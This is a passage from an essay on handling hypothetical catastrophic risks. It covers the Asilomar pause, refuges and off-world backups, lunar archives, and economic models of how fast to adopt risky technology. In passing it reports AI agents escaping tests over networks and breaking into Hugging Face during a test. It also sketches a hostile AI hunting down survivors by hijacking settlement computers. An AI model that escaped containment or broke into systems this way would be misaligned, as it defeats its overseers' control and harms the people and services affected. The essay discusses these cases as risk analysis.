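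Historians writing for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar meeting in 2025 looked beyond the meeting itself. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local rules in Greater Boston helped the biotechnology industry operate there rather than hindering research. The area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Clear rules may well have helped, though companies also had good reason to settle near Harvard and MIT. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, show that the European Molecular Biology Organization played a key part in the guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic. That makes it harder to credit the outcome to a few Americans at one meeting, and a worldwide halt needed people abroad whom other scientists trusted.

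### What made the sequence possible

In 1974 few laboratories could splice genes, and several of the people who had developed the technique signed the letter asking for the halt. Public agencies paid for much of the work, so they could later enforce rules without a new law. Researchers could test important steps on mice. Little money was at stake because, as the Asilomar participants noted, the technique had no practical application yet. But by November 1977 NIH's director was writing a report titled *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support*, and a proposal to halt the work at that point would have faced much stronger opposition.

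None of the other cases in this table fully meets all four conditions:

| | Few groups can do it | Mostly public money | Cheap contained test | Little commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for important steps | Yes |
| Particle colliders | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Messages to the stars | Only for powerful signals | No | No | Yes |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes, for now | Largely | For some steps | Yes, for now |
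| Stratospheric geoengineering | Yes, for now | Partly | For some steps | Mostly |
| Frontier AI | Yes, but others are close behind | No | For some steps, with leaks | No |

Mirror bacteria are the closest match to recombinant DNA. Scientists could copy much of the 1974 approach, but ending the halt would be harder because they can safely test only separate mirror molecules. Colliders meet three of the four conditions and lack only the contained test.

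AI differs most from recombinant DNA research in who funds it. NIH could enforce its rules by threatening to withhold grants, whereas private investors fund most frontier AI and expect a return. To get the same control over AI, a government would probably need a law, which Congress failed to pass even for recombinant DNA. AI developers also have no proven equivalent of the crippled bacterium, which would be a system that is useful in the laboratory but reliably stops working if it escapes.

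## Backups on Earth and off it

Biologists never prepared a backup against the possible dangers of recombinant DNA, meaning a way for some people to survive if the danger was real and every precaution failed. Others have proposed backups against global disasters in general, from stocked bunkers to a city on Mars. Their costs differ enormously, and several of the hypothetical dangers would destroy even the most expensive backup.

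### Prevention, response and resilience

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of protection. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start. If one does start, response stops it from becoming global. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or making recovery impossible. Pauses and contained tests belong mainly to prevention, and refuges belong to resilience.

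Let *c* be the chance that a danger gets past prevention, *g* the chance that it then gets past response, and *e* the chance that it then gets past resilience. The chance of extinction is:

*c* × *g* × *e*

Halving any of the three chances halves the result, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise looking for the one that is easiest to halve. A chance close to 100 per cent is usually hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for example, nobody can stop the damage from becoming global, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food. Each layer also becomes harder to improve as people spend more on it, so a large enough budget should normally cover all three.

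This advice does not suit every hypothetical risk. Vacuum decay would spread at the speed of light, so *g* and *e* would both be 1, and only prevention could help. People might have time to respond to an escaped microbe, and it might never reach some of them. The best way to divide the budget therefore depends on the mechanism, which people don't know when a risk is hypothetical.

### What a backup is worth

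Let *p* be the chance of a disaster that kills everyone on Earth during some period, such as the next century. Let *s* be the share of that risk that comes from dangers that would destroy the backup too, and *v* the chance that the backup can support itself in time. The backup saves humanity only if the disaster happens, the backup survives it, and the backup is ready. If readiness does not depend on the kind of disaster, it reduces the risk of extinction by:

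*p*(1 − *s*)*v*

Suppose *p* is 10 per cent, *s* is 0.8 and *v* is 0.1. The reduction is:

0.10 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002

The risk of extinction therefore falls by 0.2 percentage points, from 10 to 9.8 per cent. Prevention that made the disaster one-fiftieth less likely would reduce the risk by the same amount and also save people on Earth.

With *p* still at 10 per cent, other values give these reductions, in percentage points:

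| Share of the risk that would destroy the backup | *v* = 0.1 | *v* = 0.5 | *v* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 80 per cent | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 95 per cent | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The 10 per cent is only an illustration. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, concludes that natural threats are extremely unlikely to cause extinction, but that the risk from human activities is far more uncertain.

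A backup that survives fewer disasters can be more useful if it is ready sooner. A bunker that would protect against only a tenth of the risk, but had a 90 per cent chance of being ready in time, would reduce the risk of extinction by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the Mars settlement in the example. If the settlement would also survive everything the bunker would, and the two succeed or fail independently, adding the settlement to the bunker would reduce the risk by only about another 0.11 points.

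A backup does almost nothing for people outside it. If it saved a thousand people in a disaster that killed eight billion, it would hardly change the number of deaths, so counting expected deaths, as Kent did for colliders, gives little reason to build one. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) accepts that refuges would be expensive per life saved, but says they might be cheap per future generation that gets to exist.

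The value of a backup therefore depends heavily on moral theory. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, Gottlieb (2023) imagines that civilisation has a 1 per cent chance of lasting another billion years, with ten billion people in each century, which gives an expected 10¹⁵ future people. For someone who adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, reducing the risk by 0.2 percentage points is worth two trillion expected lives. On a strict "person-affecting" view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and nobody loses anything by never being born. Gottlieb finds this view implausible but notes that protecting people alive today could still be very valuable under it. A small distant settlement would do little to protect those people.

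### Which dangers a backup would survive

Beckstead calls a catastrophe "overkill" if it would kill even people in refuges, and he includes alien invasion, runaway AI, strangelets and self-copying nanomachines. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask how a disaster would reach the last survivors. People might carry it with them, as they carry a virus, it might be everywhere that people could live, or an agent might hunt the survivors down.

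This table combines their arguments with some inferences about particular places. It assumes that the lunar base and the Mars settlement no longer need supplies from Earth:

| Danger | Bunker | Large island | Lunar base | Mars settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Yes, if sealed in time | Yes, if it closes its borders in time | Yes, if no infected person arrives | Yes, if no infected person arrives |
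| Mirror bacteria spreading in the wild | Only while sealed | Probably not | Yes, if none arrive | Yes, if none arrive |
| Strangelets | No | No | Doubtful | Perhaps |
| Vacuum decay | No | No | No | No |
| Hostile AI that hunts survivors | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Hostile aliens able to reach the Earth | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

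Pandemics are the strongest argument for a refuge, although people might survive one without a refuge. Beckstead doubts that even an engineered virus would reach every isolated population, unless someone sprayed it from aircraft or it spread through animals. A long incubation period would make the virus more dangerous, because people could carry it into a refuge before anyone fell ill. The months-long journey to Mars would act as a quarantine if the crew followed quarantine rules more strictly than NASA did in 1969.

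Mirror bacteria could make an off-world settlement much more useful. If they spread through soil and water and killed crops, people in a bunker might survive until their food ran out but then have nowhere safe to go. A self-sufficient settlement could survive even if the Earth never recovered. It would still have to keep the bacteria out, perhaps by refusing all later arrivals.

If strangelets shrank the Earth to a ball 100 metres in radius, the collapse would release gravitational energy equal to more than a thousand years of the Sun's output. If most of that energy came out as radiation within a few days, it would almost certainly kill people on the Moon and probably those on Mars, even if no strangelets reached Mars. If the collapse were slow enough, both groups might survive. A vacuum-decay bubble that began on Earth would reach the Moon in little more than a second and Mars in less than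 half an hour.

Hostile AI is harder to classify because its reach depends on its abilities and goals. If an AI system started a nuclear war by mistake and the war destroyed the system too, people in bunkers or on Mars might survive. But an AI with the goal of removing every possible threat could anticipate where people would hide. It could attack a Mars settlement by radio within minutes if it found a way into the computers that the settlers would depend on for air and water.

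Aliens who could travel between stars could reach a colony on Mars almost as easily as they could reach Earth. A hidden bunker might escape their notice, but nobody can estimate how likely that is without knowing what they can detect. A backup is therefore a poor substitute for deciding carefully whether to send a message to extraterrestrials.

### Bunkers, submarines and islands

Many potential refuges already exist. Beckstead reports that Switzerland has about 300,000 communal bunkers, stocked with food for four and a half months. By one account, they could hold the country's entire population. Nuclear submarines can stay under water for more than 90 days, and a typical American crew has over 100 people. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples know how to live without modern industry, though they may be vulnerable to ordinary diseases.

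In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green consider converted nuclear submarines one of the most cost-effective kinds of refuge. A submarine is mobile and already has equipment for life under water. But Beckstead notes that a crew needs both men and women to repopulate the world, and ninety days under water would not outlast a long epidemic unless the crew could find supplies elsewhere.

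*Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) describes a more demanding design, a "gold standard" refuge that needs nothing from the Earth's surface and could be underground, under water or in space. People should live there all the time, because nobody knows when a catastrophe will come. The refuge also needs enough founders to repopulate the world, a way to monitor conditions outside, and resources such as seeds, tools and libraries.

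Feeding a refuge's occupants for long would be difficult. Stockpiles take up much of the space. Growing crops also improves the air, but may require energy or light from the surface. Chemical synthesis uses less energy but may produce unpleasant food. An underground refuge would also overheat unless it could release waste heat into, for example, rock, groundwater or a glacier. Some desirable qualities also conflict. For instance, secrecy protects a refuge from desperate outsiders but makes it harder for the intended occupants to reach.

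The economist Robin Hanson argues that a permanent refuge for as few as 100 people could significantly improve humanity's chances. Jason Matheny supports the idea and cites a study that found fewer than 100 founders settled the Americas. The philosopher Karim Jebari proposes underground refuges with people always inside, partly to protect against disasters nobody has foreseen.

Beckstead is sceptical of refuges. He says a refuge would help only if a catastrophe happened, the people inside survived it, and they could help civilisation recover when others could not. Most of the disasters he considers fail at least one of these conditions. In a famine caused by a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, for example, people outside would still have far more food, tools and skills than a refuge could hold. A refuge might help because its people were isolated from the fighting or better organised,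 but farmers, survivalists and armed groups with grain stores might also survive.

He applies the same reasoning to Jebari's unforeseen disasters. If nearly all known disasters are too destructive or not destructive enough for refuges to matter, unknown ones will probably be similar. This is reasonable but not very strong evidence, because a list of known disasters leaves out mechanisms that nobody has thought of. Scientists published their warning about mirror bacteria ten years after he wrote. A sealed refuge could protect people from the bacteria for a while. But without a way to make the surface safe again, it would fail because the environmental damage would last too long, which is a reason he gives for other disasters.

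The COVID-19 pandemic was a limited test of whether whole regions can serve as refuges. The Society for Risk Analysis's *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) reports that Baum and the geographer Vanessa Adams judged China and Western Australia successful refuges during the first two years. China's example suggests that a refuge does not have to be remote or an island. But both places kept trading with the outside world, so their success does not show that they could manage alone after other societies collapsed. A virus with a longer incubation period would also have been harder to keep out.

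*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, August 2026) compared regions using research on pandemics, infrastructure failure and disasters that block sunlight. It found no region resilient to all three. Australia did best, partly because it grows a lot of food and is far from most likely nuclear targets, although its alliance with the United States may put it at greater risk. The paper suggests that Tasmania might be "a refuge in a refuge".

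Some islands could run short of fuel or medicine if trade stopped, and some have volcanoes or low coasts exposed to tsunamis. Jehn and colleagues also found that good government and low inequality may matter more than geography. They treat their country comparisons as illustrations, not a ranking, because some come from applying a general list of strengths to countries that the research did not mention. They did not study strangelets or hostile AI, so Australia's advantages are not evidence that it would be safer from either.

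### What the Moon and Mars would require

Nobody has yet lived in a settlement that could survive without Earth. *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (2019), an essay about existential risk, compares such a settlement with Antarctic bases, nuclear submarines, the International Space Station and Biosphere 2. None is a close match. Spacecraft regularly resupply the station. Biosphere 2, a large sealed greenhouse in Arizona, came closer to self-sufficiency, but its operators had to add oxygen during the first crew's two-year stay in the early 1990s.

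Gottlieb cites an estimate by Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt that building a Martian colony able to feed a million people would take at least a century. The settlers would also have to produce air, clean water, medicines and replacement parts for their machines.

A Mars settlement may not need a million people. Hanson's 100 survivors could start again as hunters and gatherers because Earth has breathable air and food. Settlers on Mars would need a working industrial society from the day supplies stopped, and Hanson says that 100 people could not support one. The minimum for Mars is probably far above the number needed to avoid inbreeding, but nobody knows how far.

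The longer a settlement takes to become self-sufficient, the lower *v* is. Suppose the risk is spread evenly over the next hundred years. If a settlement is sure to become self-sufficient in year 90, it is ready for only the last tenth of the risk, so *v* is 0.1. If it takes the full hundred years, *v* is zero for that century, though the settlement could still protect people against later dangers.

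Some disasters would require much less. If a pandemic died out within two years, the people on a lunar base could restart the human population without ever growing their own food, provided there were enough of them and they had three years of supplies and a reliable way home. The same base would not help if the Earth stayed uninhabitable. To judge whether a settlement is "self-sufficient", we therefore need to know how long it has to last and whether the settlers can return.

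Official plans are for research bases, which are much less ambitious than self-sufficient settlements. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb, 2022) reported that NASA planned a base camp on the Moon by the end of the decade and that China planned a research station near the lunar south pole. SpaceX had a technical plan for settling Mars. As of late 2026, there is no settlement on either world, nobody has travelled to Mars, and no mission has brought a sample back from there.

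A first lunar base could still be a useful step if people build it for other reasons. Baum and colleagues suggest adding refuges to missions that governments or companies already plan for science, politics or commerce. The benefits of the refuge then need to outweigh only the extra cost, such as larger food stores or more living space. This is the most persuasive economic case for a refuge in space, but it does not justify paying for an entire Mars programme as protection against a disaster while cheaper refuges on Earth remain unbuilt.

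### Garrett's proposal for AI

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare in the universe?* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett argues that people should regulate AI and settle other planets to reduce the danger from it. Astronomers have found no signs of other civilisations, and one possible explanation is a "great filter", an obstacle that stops almost every civilisation from spreading. Garrett proposes that the filter is artificial superintelligence, which civilisations develop before they can settle other worlds and which then destroys them.

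He tests the idea with the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy are sending radio signals at any time. One group of factors covers the rate at which suitable planets form, which he takes as about 0.1 a year. Another covers the chance that life, intelligence and technology appear on such a planet. Optimistic astronomers put that at about 0.1 as well. If *L* is the number of years a civilisation keeps transmitting, the number of civilisations is:

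*N* = 0.1 × 0.1 × *L* = 0.01*L*

If AI ends civilisations after 100 to 200 years, *N* is only 1 or 2, so it is unsurprising that astronomers have found no others.

But this does not show that civilisations die young. Garrett gets his value of *L* by assuming that AI destroys them before they can spread, then finds the result consistent with the silence. Rare life would explain the silence just as well. He mentions that biologists often suggest the chance of life arising is many orders of magnitude below 0.1. If it were one in a million, *N* would be 0.1 even if each civilisation lasted a million years.

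The theory also has to explain why we haven't detected any machine civilisations. A superintelligence that killed its makers might build and explore for much longer than they had, and Garrett says that machine civilisations would be especially well adapted to space. His filter therefore works only if the machines usually die too or remain undetectable. A nuclear war started by military AI could destroy both the machines and their makers, but an AI that deliberately replaced its makers would probably survive.

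His case for settling other planets has a similar weakness. He expects that if AI destroyed the people on one planet, people elsewhere might survive and learn from the failure. This could be true of an accident confined to Earth, but it is much less likely if the AI can travel through space more easily than people can. He also suggests using separate planets to test advanced AI without risking everyone. Distance would be a poor barrier if the planets stayed in radio contact, since AI agents have already used network connections to escape from tests on Earth.

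Timing is an even greater problem. Garrett thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement may take many decades or even centuries. On those estimates, *v* is close to zero for the danger he fears most. He acknowledges that AI might speed up the work, but the advances in AI needed for this would also bring the danger closer.

Most of the reduction in risk would therefore have to come from regulation, which he calls "very difficult, if not impossible". Even so, regulation could be the better use of resources. In the earlier example, a backup reduced a 10 per cent risk by 0.2 percentage points. Halving that risk would reduce it by 5 points, so a regulatory effort with a 5 per cent chance of halving it would reduce it by 0.25 points on average. Regulation that slowed dangerous development would also give people more time to build a backup. His two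 recommendations work best together, but the argument from the silence of the galaxy adds little to the case for either.

### Archives

An archive preserves knowledge instead of people. Ezell and colleagues propose storing books, research papers, films, images of the Earth and genetic information on the Moon. The system would also record events leading up to a catastrophe, like the flight recorder in an aircraft, so that survivors could learn what went wrong.

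The amount of data is manageable. They estimate the initial collection at about 10.7 million gigabytes, most of it genetic information. The builders could load this before launch and then send updates by laser. In 2013, NASA demonstrated a laser link with a spacecraft orbiting the Moon. It carried 622 million bits a second to Earth, but only about 20 million a second to the spacecraft. A continuous link to the Moon at the faster rate could carry about 2.5 million gigabytes a year, roughly 60 times what they expect from new books, papers and films. Even the slower rate would be enough for those, but sending all the new satellite images they expect would take nearly four times the capacity of the faster link.

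Equipment for an archive on the Moon would have to survive radiation and extreme temperatures, but people or robots there could repair and upgrade it, so the storage would not need to last thousands of years unattended. The archive would then depend on a settlement that can continue without Earth. Settlers cannot use the knowledge if they die when their supplies stop, and survivors on Earth may have no way to reach it.

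Archives on Earth are easier to build and maintain. The Memory of Mankind project stores records in a salt mine on ceramic tablets, which last much longer than digital storage. Ezell and colleagues warn that even remote archives might not survive a disaster and that survivors might not know where to look. Several well-publicised copies would reduce both problems. In a pandemic or a collapse of trade, they would probably help more people than a library on the Moon. A lunar copy has a clear advantage only if the Earth becomes unusable and the Moon remains inhabited.

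Knowledge also has to suit the survivors' circumstances. Hanson points out that machines would break down and many modern books would be of little use to a tiny population. Instructions for growing food and making simple tools could be more valuable at first than a complete scientific library.

### War, suffering and weaker prevention

Baum lists space settlement among technologies that promise large benefits without a great downside dilemma. But Gottlieb names the philosopher Phil Torres and the political scientist Daniel Deudney among the writers who fear that spreading into space could lead to disaster, including suffering on a scale impossible on one planet. Gottlieb sets out what people would need to know to settle the dispute, but does not try to settle it himself.

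In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), the astronomer Milan Ćirković summarises and criticises Torres's argument. As Ćirković presents it, Torres expects settlers to evolve into many species with different cultures and politics. They would live in constant fear of attack and often go to war. Some might also run computer simulations full of suffering beings.

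Ćirković's strongest reply is that these fears mostly concern settlements spread across a galaxy or beyond. Messages between planets in the Solar System take minutes or hours, so people on Mars and Earth could still negotiate, whereas messages across a galaxy can take thousands of years. Torres's worries about weapons that could destroy whole galaxies also seem remote. Ćirković calculates that tearing apart the stars of the Milky Way would require converting more than 3,000 Suns' worth of matter entirely into energy. These objections to settling the galaxy therefore don't necessarily apply to a backup on Mars.

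Ćirković is less convincing when he predicts that beings who are no longer products of natural selection would probably be peaceful. Aggression in humans has evolutionary origins, but societies can also fight because they have incompatible aims or cannot trust each other's promises. He accepts that such conflicts could exist, but leaves it to Torres to show that they would cause wars. Those who claim that settling space makes humanity safer should have to provide some evidence too.

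War between planets would not require new species or exotic weapons. For instance, settlers who could move asteroids for mining or defence might also be able to aim one at the Earth. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this risk, but even a small increase could cancel the benefit of a settlement. In the example where a backup lowers the risk of extinction from 10 to 9.8 per cent, the benefit disappears if building the settlement raises the original risk by slightly more than 0.2 percentage points.

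*The nutshell kings* (Ćirković, 2022) answers that people already have weapons that could make their only planet uninhabitable, and that this threat will remain as long as they live on just one. This is a good reason to want a backup, but it does not show that building one would leave the danger of war unchanged.

He also says that arguments about suffering in space depend on negative utilitarianism, a minority view that only preventing suffering matters. Gottlieb's framework shows that a less extreme view can lead to the same conclusion. Suppose a future in space would contain 100 units of happiness and 60 of suffering. The total is +40 if the two count equally, but −20 if suffering counts double. The dispute therefore depends on how much suffering there would be as well as how much it matters, and nobody can predict the amount of suffering in societies that may not exist for centuries.

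The objection that a backup could weaken prevention applies much sooner. Money and engineers devoted to Mars are not available for disease surveillance or AI safety, and leaders might take more risks if they believed humanity had somewhere else to live. Ćirković notes that obesity costs the United States about 12 times as much each year as its national space programme. That suggests a rich country could afford to spend more on both prevention and space, although a self-sufficient settlement would cost far more than the present programme. No one has measured whether having a backup makes people more reckless. In the example, the backup's benefit would be cancelled if people became about 2 per cent more likely to cause the disaster.

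Ćirković's long-term argument is harder to dismiss. The Earth's biosphere is a single system, and natural disasters will eventually threaten anyone who depends on it. But he puts the annual chance of an asteroid causing extinction at about one in 100 million, so that danger alone gives little reason to rush. Human-made dangers may be much more urgent, but a settlement might make those worse. While settlers still need regular supplies from the Earth, they have a strong reason to avoid war with it. They lose that reason as they become self-sufficient, which is also when the settlement starts to work as a backup.

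## Choosing the order and the pace

A refuge that takes 50 years to build gives no protection against a technology that arrives in 10. People who plan to take the steps one at a time, with the backup last, are assuming that the danger won't arrive before they finish. They could instead take several steps at once, or begin some before they know whether the danger is real. They also have to decide how quickly to adopt the technology while they are still learning about it.

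### When the steps can run in turn

Taking the steps in turn is the cheapest plan, because people pay for each step only if the one before it gave them a reason to. The plan makes sense if there is time to finish the early steps before the technology arrives, people can study the danger before it can cause harm, someone can restrain everybody able to trigger it, and people can trust a finding that there is no danger.

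Biologists in 1974 were in roughly this position. Trust in the results was the weakest point because the animal tests covered only one virus.

How the plan should change depends on which premise fails. If there is too little time, the steps have to overlap. If nobody can study the danger safely, as with sending messages to the stars, a pause has no natural end. If some people will go ahead regardless, they have to reach an agreement before the research is finished. If a study can miss a real danger, people should keep some rules and backups even after it finds nothing. In the earlier calculation about delay, such a result lowered the chance of danger only from one in 2,000 to one in 3,600.

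How long a society should wait before acting depends on how fast people learn about the danger compared with how fast it grows. In its discussion of climate policy, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but that early action is better when learning is slow and the climate may soon pass a point of no return.

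### Learning by waiting

People can learn about a technology by waiting while scientists study it, or by using it and seeing what happens. Economists give opposite advice about how fast to adopt it depending on which kind of learning they assume.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that people learn by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster at an unknown date. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become. Some of those sectors can switch back to the old technology, but the damage to the others is permanent.

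Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. If the chance was *μ*₀ at the start, and a real disaster strikes at a rate of *λ* a year, the chance after *t* quiet years is:

*μ* = *μ*₀*e*^(−*λt*) ÷ (*μ*₀*e*^(−*λt*) + 1 − *μ*₀)

Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which *μ*₀ is 20 per cent and a real disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, so *λ* is 0.05. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* falls to about 8 per cent.

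A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain this year is larger than the loss it risks. That expected loss is:

*μ* × *λ* × (chance of being stuck) × (lasting loss if stuck)

As *μ* falls, the risk becomes worth taking, first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm and later in the others. Adoption therefore starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

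In the example, the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, people discount the future at 4 per cent, and half of the sectors would be stuck. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The formula then gives these results for two possible growth rates of the new technology:

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Sectors that should have switched, at 2.6 per cent growth | At 3.8 per cent growth |
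|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 per cent | 3 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 30 | 5 per cent | 29 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 40 | 3 per cent | 78 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 50 | 2 per cent | All | 58 per cent |
| 60 | 1 per cent | All | All |

The faster-growing technology starts slightly sooner, because it outperforms the old one sooner, but it takes about 15 years longer to reach every sector. One reason is that the damage grows along with the technology. At a 4 per cent discount rate, a yearly loss that starts at 1 and grows by 2.6 per cent a year has a present value of 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, the present value is 500. The other reason is that most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future, so society loses relatively little by waiting a few years.

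This conclusion depends on assuming that a more powerful technology does proportionately more damage. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption could be best if rules or other measures could prevent misuse. They also say the true values of their parameters are very uncertain, so the 40 or 60 years are an illustration, not a forecast.

In this model, private firms would adopt the new technology too fast because other people bear part of the damage. They might also adopt it across sectors in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could profit from a use of AI that spread disinformation and harmed democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator could improve matters by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

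The case for gradual adoption is much weaker if society could not recover from the first disaster. In the model, adopting slowly limits the damage because most sectors are still using the old technology when the disaster strikes. If a disaster in one sector would kill everybody, keeping the technology out of the other sectors would save nobody. If one user is as likely to trigger the disaster as a thousand, the best plan is for nobody to adopt the technology until the chance that it is dangerous is low enough, and then to adopt it everywhere. While nobody is using it, years without a disaster are evidence of safety only if a real danger would have shown up some other way, such as in a laboratory.

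### Learning by doing

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people discover a technology's harms only by using it, not by waiting, and that more use makes discovery more likely. This usually favours faster adoption.

His model has two periods. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period but also does 3 units of damage if it is harmful, and that results in the second period count for 0.9 as much as those in the first. Let the chance that it is harmful be 35 per cent. Someone who could learn nothing would refuse it, since the expected value of each period is:

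1 − (0.35 × 3) = −0.05

But suppose using it everywhere in the first period would reveal for certain whether it is harmful, and people could then stop. They would keep it only if it was safe, which has a 65 per cent chance. The total expected value is then:

−0.05 + (0.9 × 0.65 × 1) ≈ 0.54

The small expected loss in the first period is a price worth paying for the information.

If people can't withdraw the technology, they should be more careful. With the same payoffs, they should start by adopting it at about 46 per cent of full scale, which still gives them a fair chance of discovering any harm but leaves them stuck with less of it. The chance to learn by doing leads pessimists to adopt more than they otherwise would, and optimists to adopt less. For example, a more optimistic person who put the chance of harm at 25 per cent would adopt the technology fully if there were nothing to learn,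 but should begin at about 78 per cent when there is.

Gans calls the kind of learning that Acemoglu and Lensman assume "lab learning", because people can do it without putting the technology on the market. He thinks it works well for products such as medicines, which behave much the same in a trial as in ordinary use. It works less well where the harm depends on how people react. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless at first and change behaviour only after millions of people have used it.

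He writes mainly about harms that societies would survive, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument for speed fails if the first harm is extinction. In his model, bad news is useful because people can act on it in the second period, and after an extinction there is no second period. If the harm would cause extinction, with damage of 1,000 instead of 3, going ahead is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below about one in 530, and the prospect of learning from the trial does not raise that limit.

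Learning by doing can still help with a catastrophic danger if smaller failures come first. For example, OpenAI tightened its controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. But no one can count on such a warning. Some dangers have a threshold, and people learn where it is only by crossing it. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) models the use of a reserve, such as a stock of fish, that will collapse if it falls below an unknown level. As long as the reserve stays above its previous low, there is no risk of collapse but also nothing new to learn. Each new low provides information but might cause the collapse. Similarly, years of safe use of one AI model are limited evidence about a much more capable one.

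### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Regulators often won't know which kind of learning a company is doing. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) extend their earlier work on quotas to a developer that learns both by waiting and by doing. The developer can scale a technology up but never down. It knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because it ignores some of the harm or collects an unusually large share of the gains.

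They prove that the best policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that can rise over time as the regulator learns more. At each date, the regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The developer can do as it likes below the cap without paying any tax.

A small example shows how the cap depends on what people expect to learn. Suppose a technology at scale *l* produces a gain of *l* each year if it is beneficial and a loss of *l* + 0.01*l*² if it is harmful. The regulator thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is beneficial. If nobody learns anything more, the expected value each year is 0.2*l* − 0.004*l*², and the best cap is 25.

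Now suppose that a study will finish in a year. It is equally likely to raise the chance that the technology is beneficial to 80 per cent or lower it to 40 per cent. After good news, the regulator will want a scale of 150. After bad news, it will want zero but will be stuck with whatever the developer has already built. Counting both years equally, the part of the expected value that depends on the first year's scale is:

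(0.2*l* − 0.004*l*²) + ½(−0.2*l* − 0.006*l*²) = 0.1*l* − 0.007*l*²

This is highest when *l* is about 7. The prospect of the study is a reason to start at 7 instead of 25, and then either jump to 150 or stop.

The speed limit gives the regulator the highest expected payoff that any policy could guarantee. If the developer has no private information, the regulator can't do better than steering the technology directly, and the cap achieves the same result. If the developer knows more, the regulator loses nothing by letting it stay below the cap, because a developer that likes to gamble will slow down only when, given what it knows, slowing down is also good for everyone else.

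Of the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one a regulator would never have a reason to abandon, at least when the technology has a finite number of possible levels. That matters because developers may ignore a threat they expect the regulator to withdraw.

The policy is less useful when the first harm is irreversible. The proof assumes that harm grows smoothly from zero as the technology scales up, so it doesn't cover a disaster that would be just as bad at the smallest scale. If even a tiny trial could be fatal, a regulator following the same logic would keep the cap at zero until people had learned enough by waiting. Like the quota, the cap also depends on the regulator's starting probability, which is disputed.

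Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the limit for AI should be or who should set it. They think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, the month before the attack on Hugging Face.

### When slowing down adds danger

Moving slowly makes a technology safer only if people use the extra time well, and it can make some dangers worse. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies a distinction between two sources of danger from AI. "State hazard" comes from the existence of a model with a given ability, so it builds up every month. "Step hazard" comes from moving to a more capable model whose properties nobody knows yet. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, which leaves the step hazard unchanged and adds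 to the state hazard. A pause stops the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard keeps building because existing models remain in use.

Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if safety research reduces the danger faster than the extra months add to it. Gan works through a scenario using figures from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms the best human experts at virtually everything, and the chance of catastrophe along the way is 75 per cent. A rival could catch up if development took more than about 12 months longer, so the developer has at most about 30 months in total.

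Without any protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the scenario's monthly limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If a company put all its computing power into that research, each halving would take about 2.9 months and the whole reduction roughly 17 months. If the research were less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, the company could not meet both the safety limit and the 30-month deadline.

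Gan studies a plan in which the company does safety research first, then develops the technology at the original pace but with a later start. Computing power quadruples in a year in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late can match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. Even if the research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent. Customers lose about 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

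These figures are no more reliable than the forecasts behind them, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Delaying that research may also have advantages, since researchers might learn faster with better models. But a late pause can't undo risks that people have already taken, which is a strong argument for doing at least some of the research early.

### The unilateralist's curse

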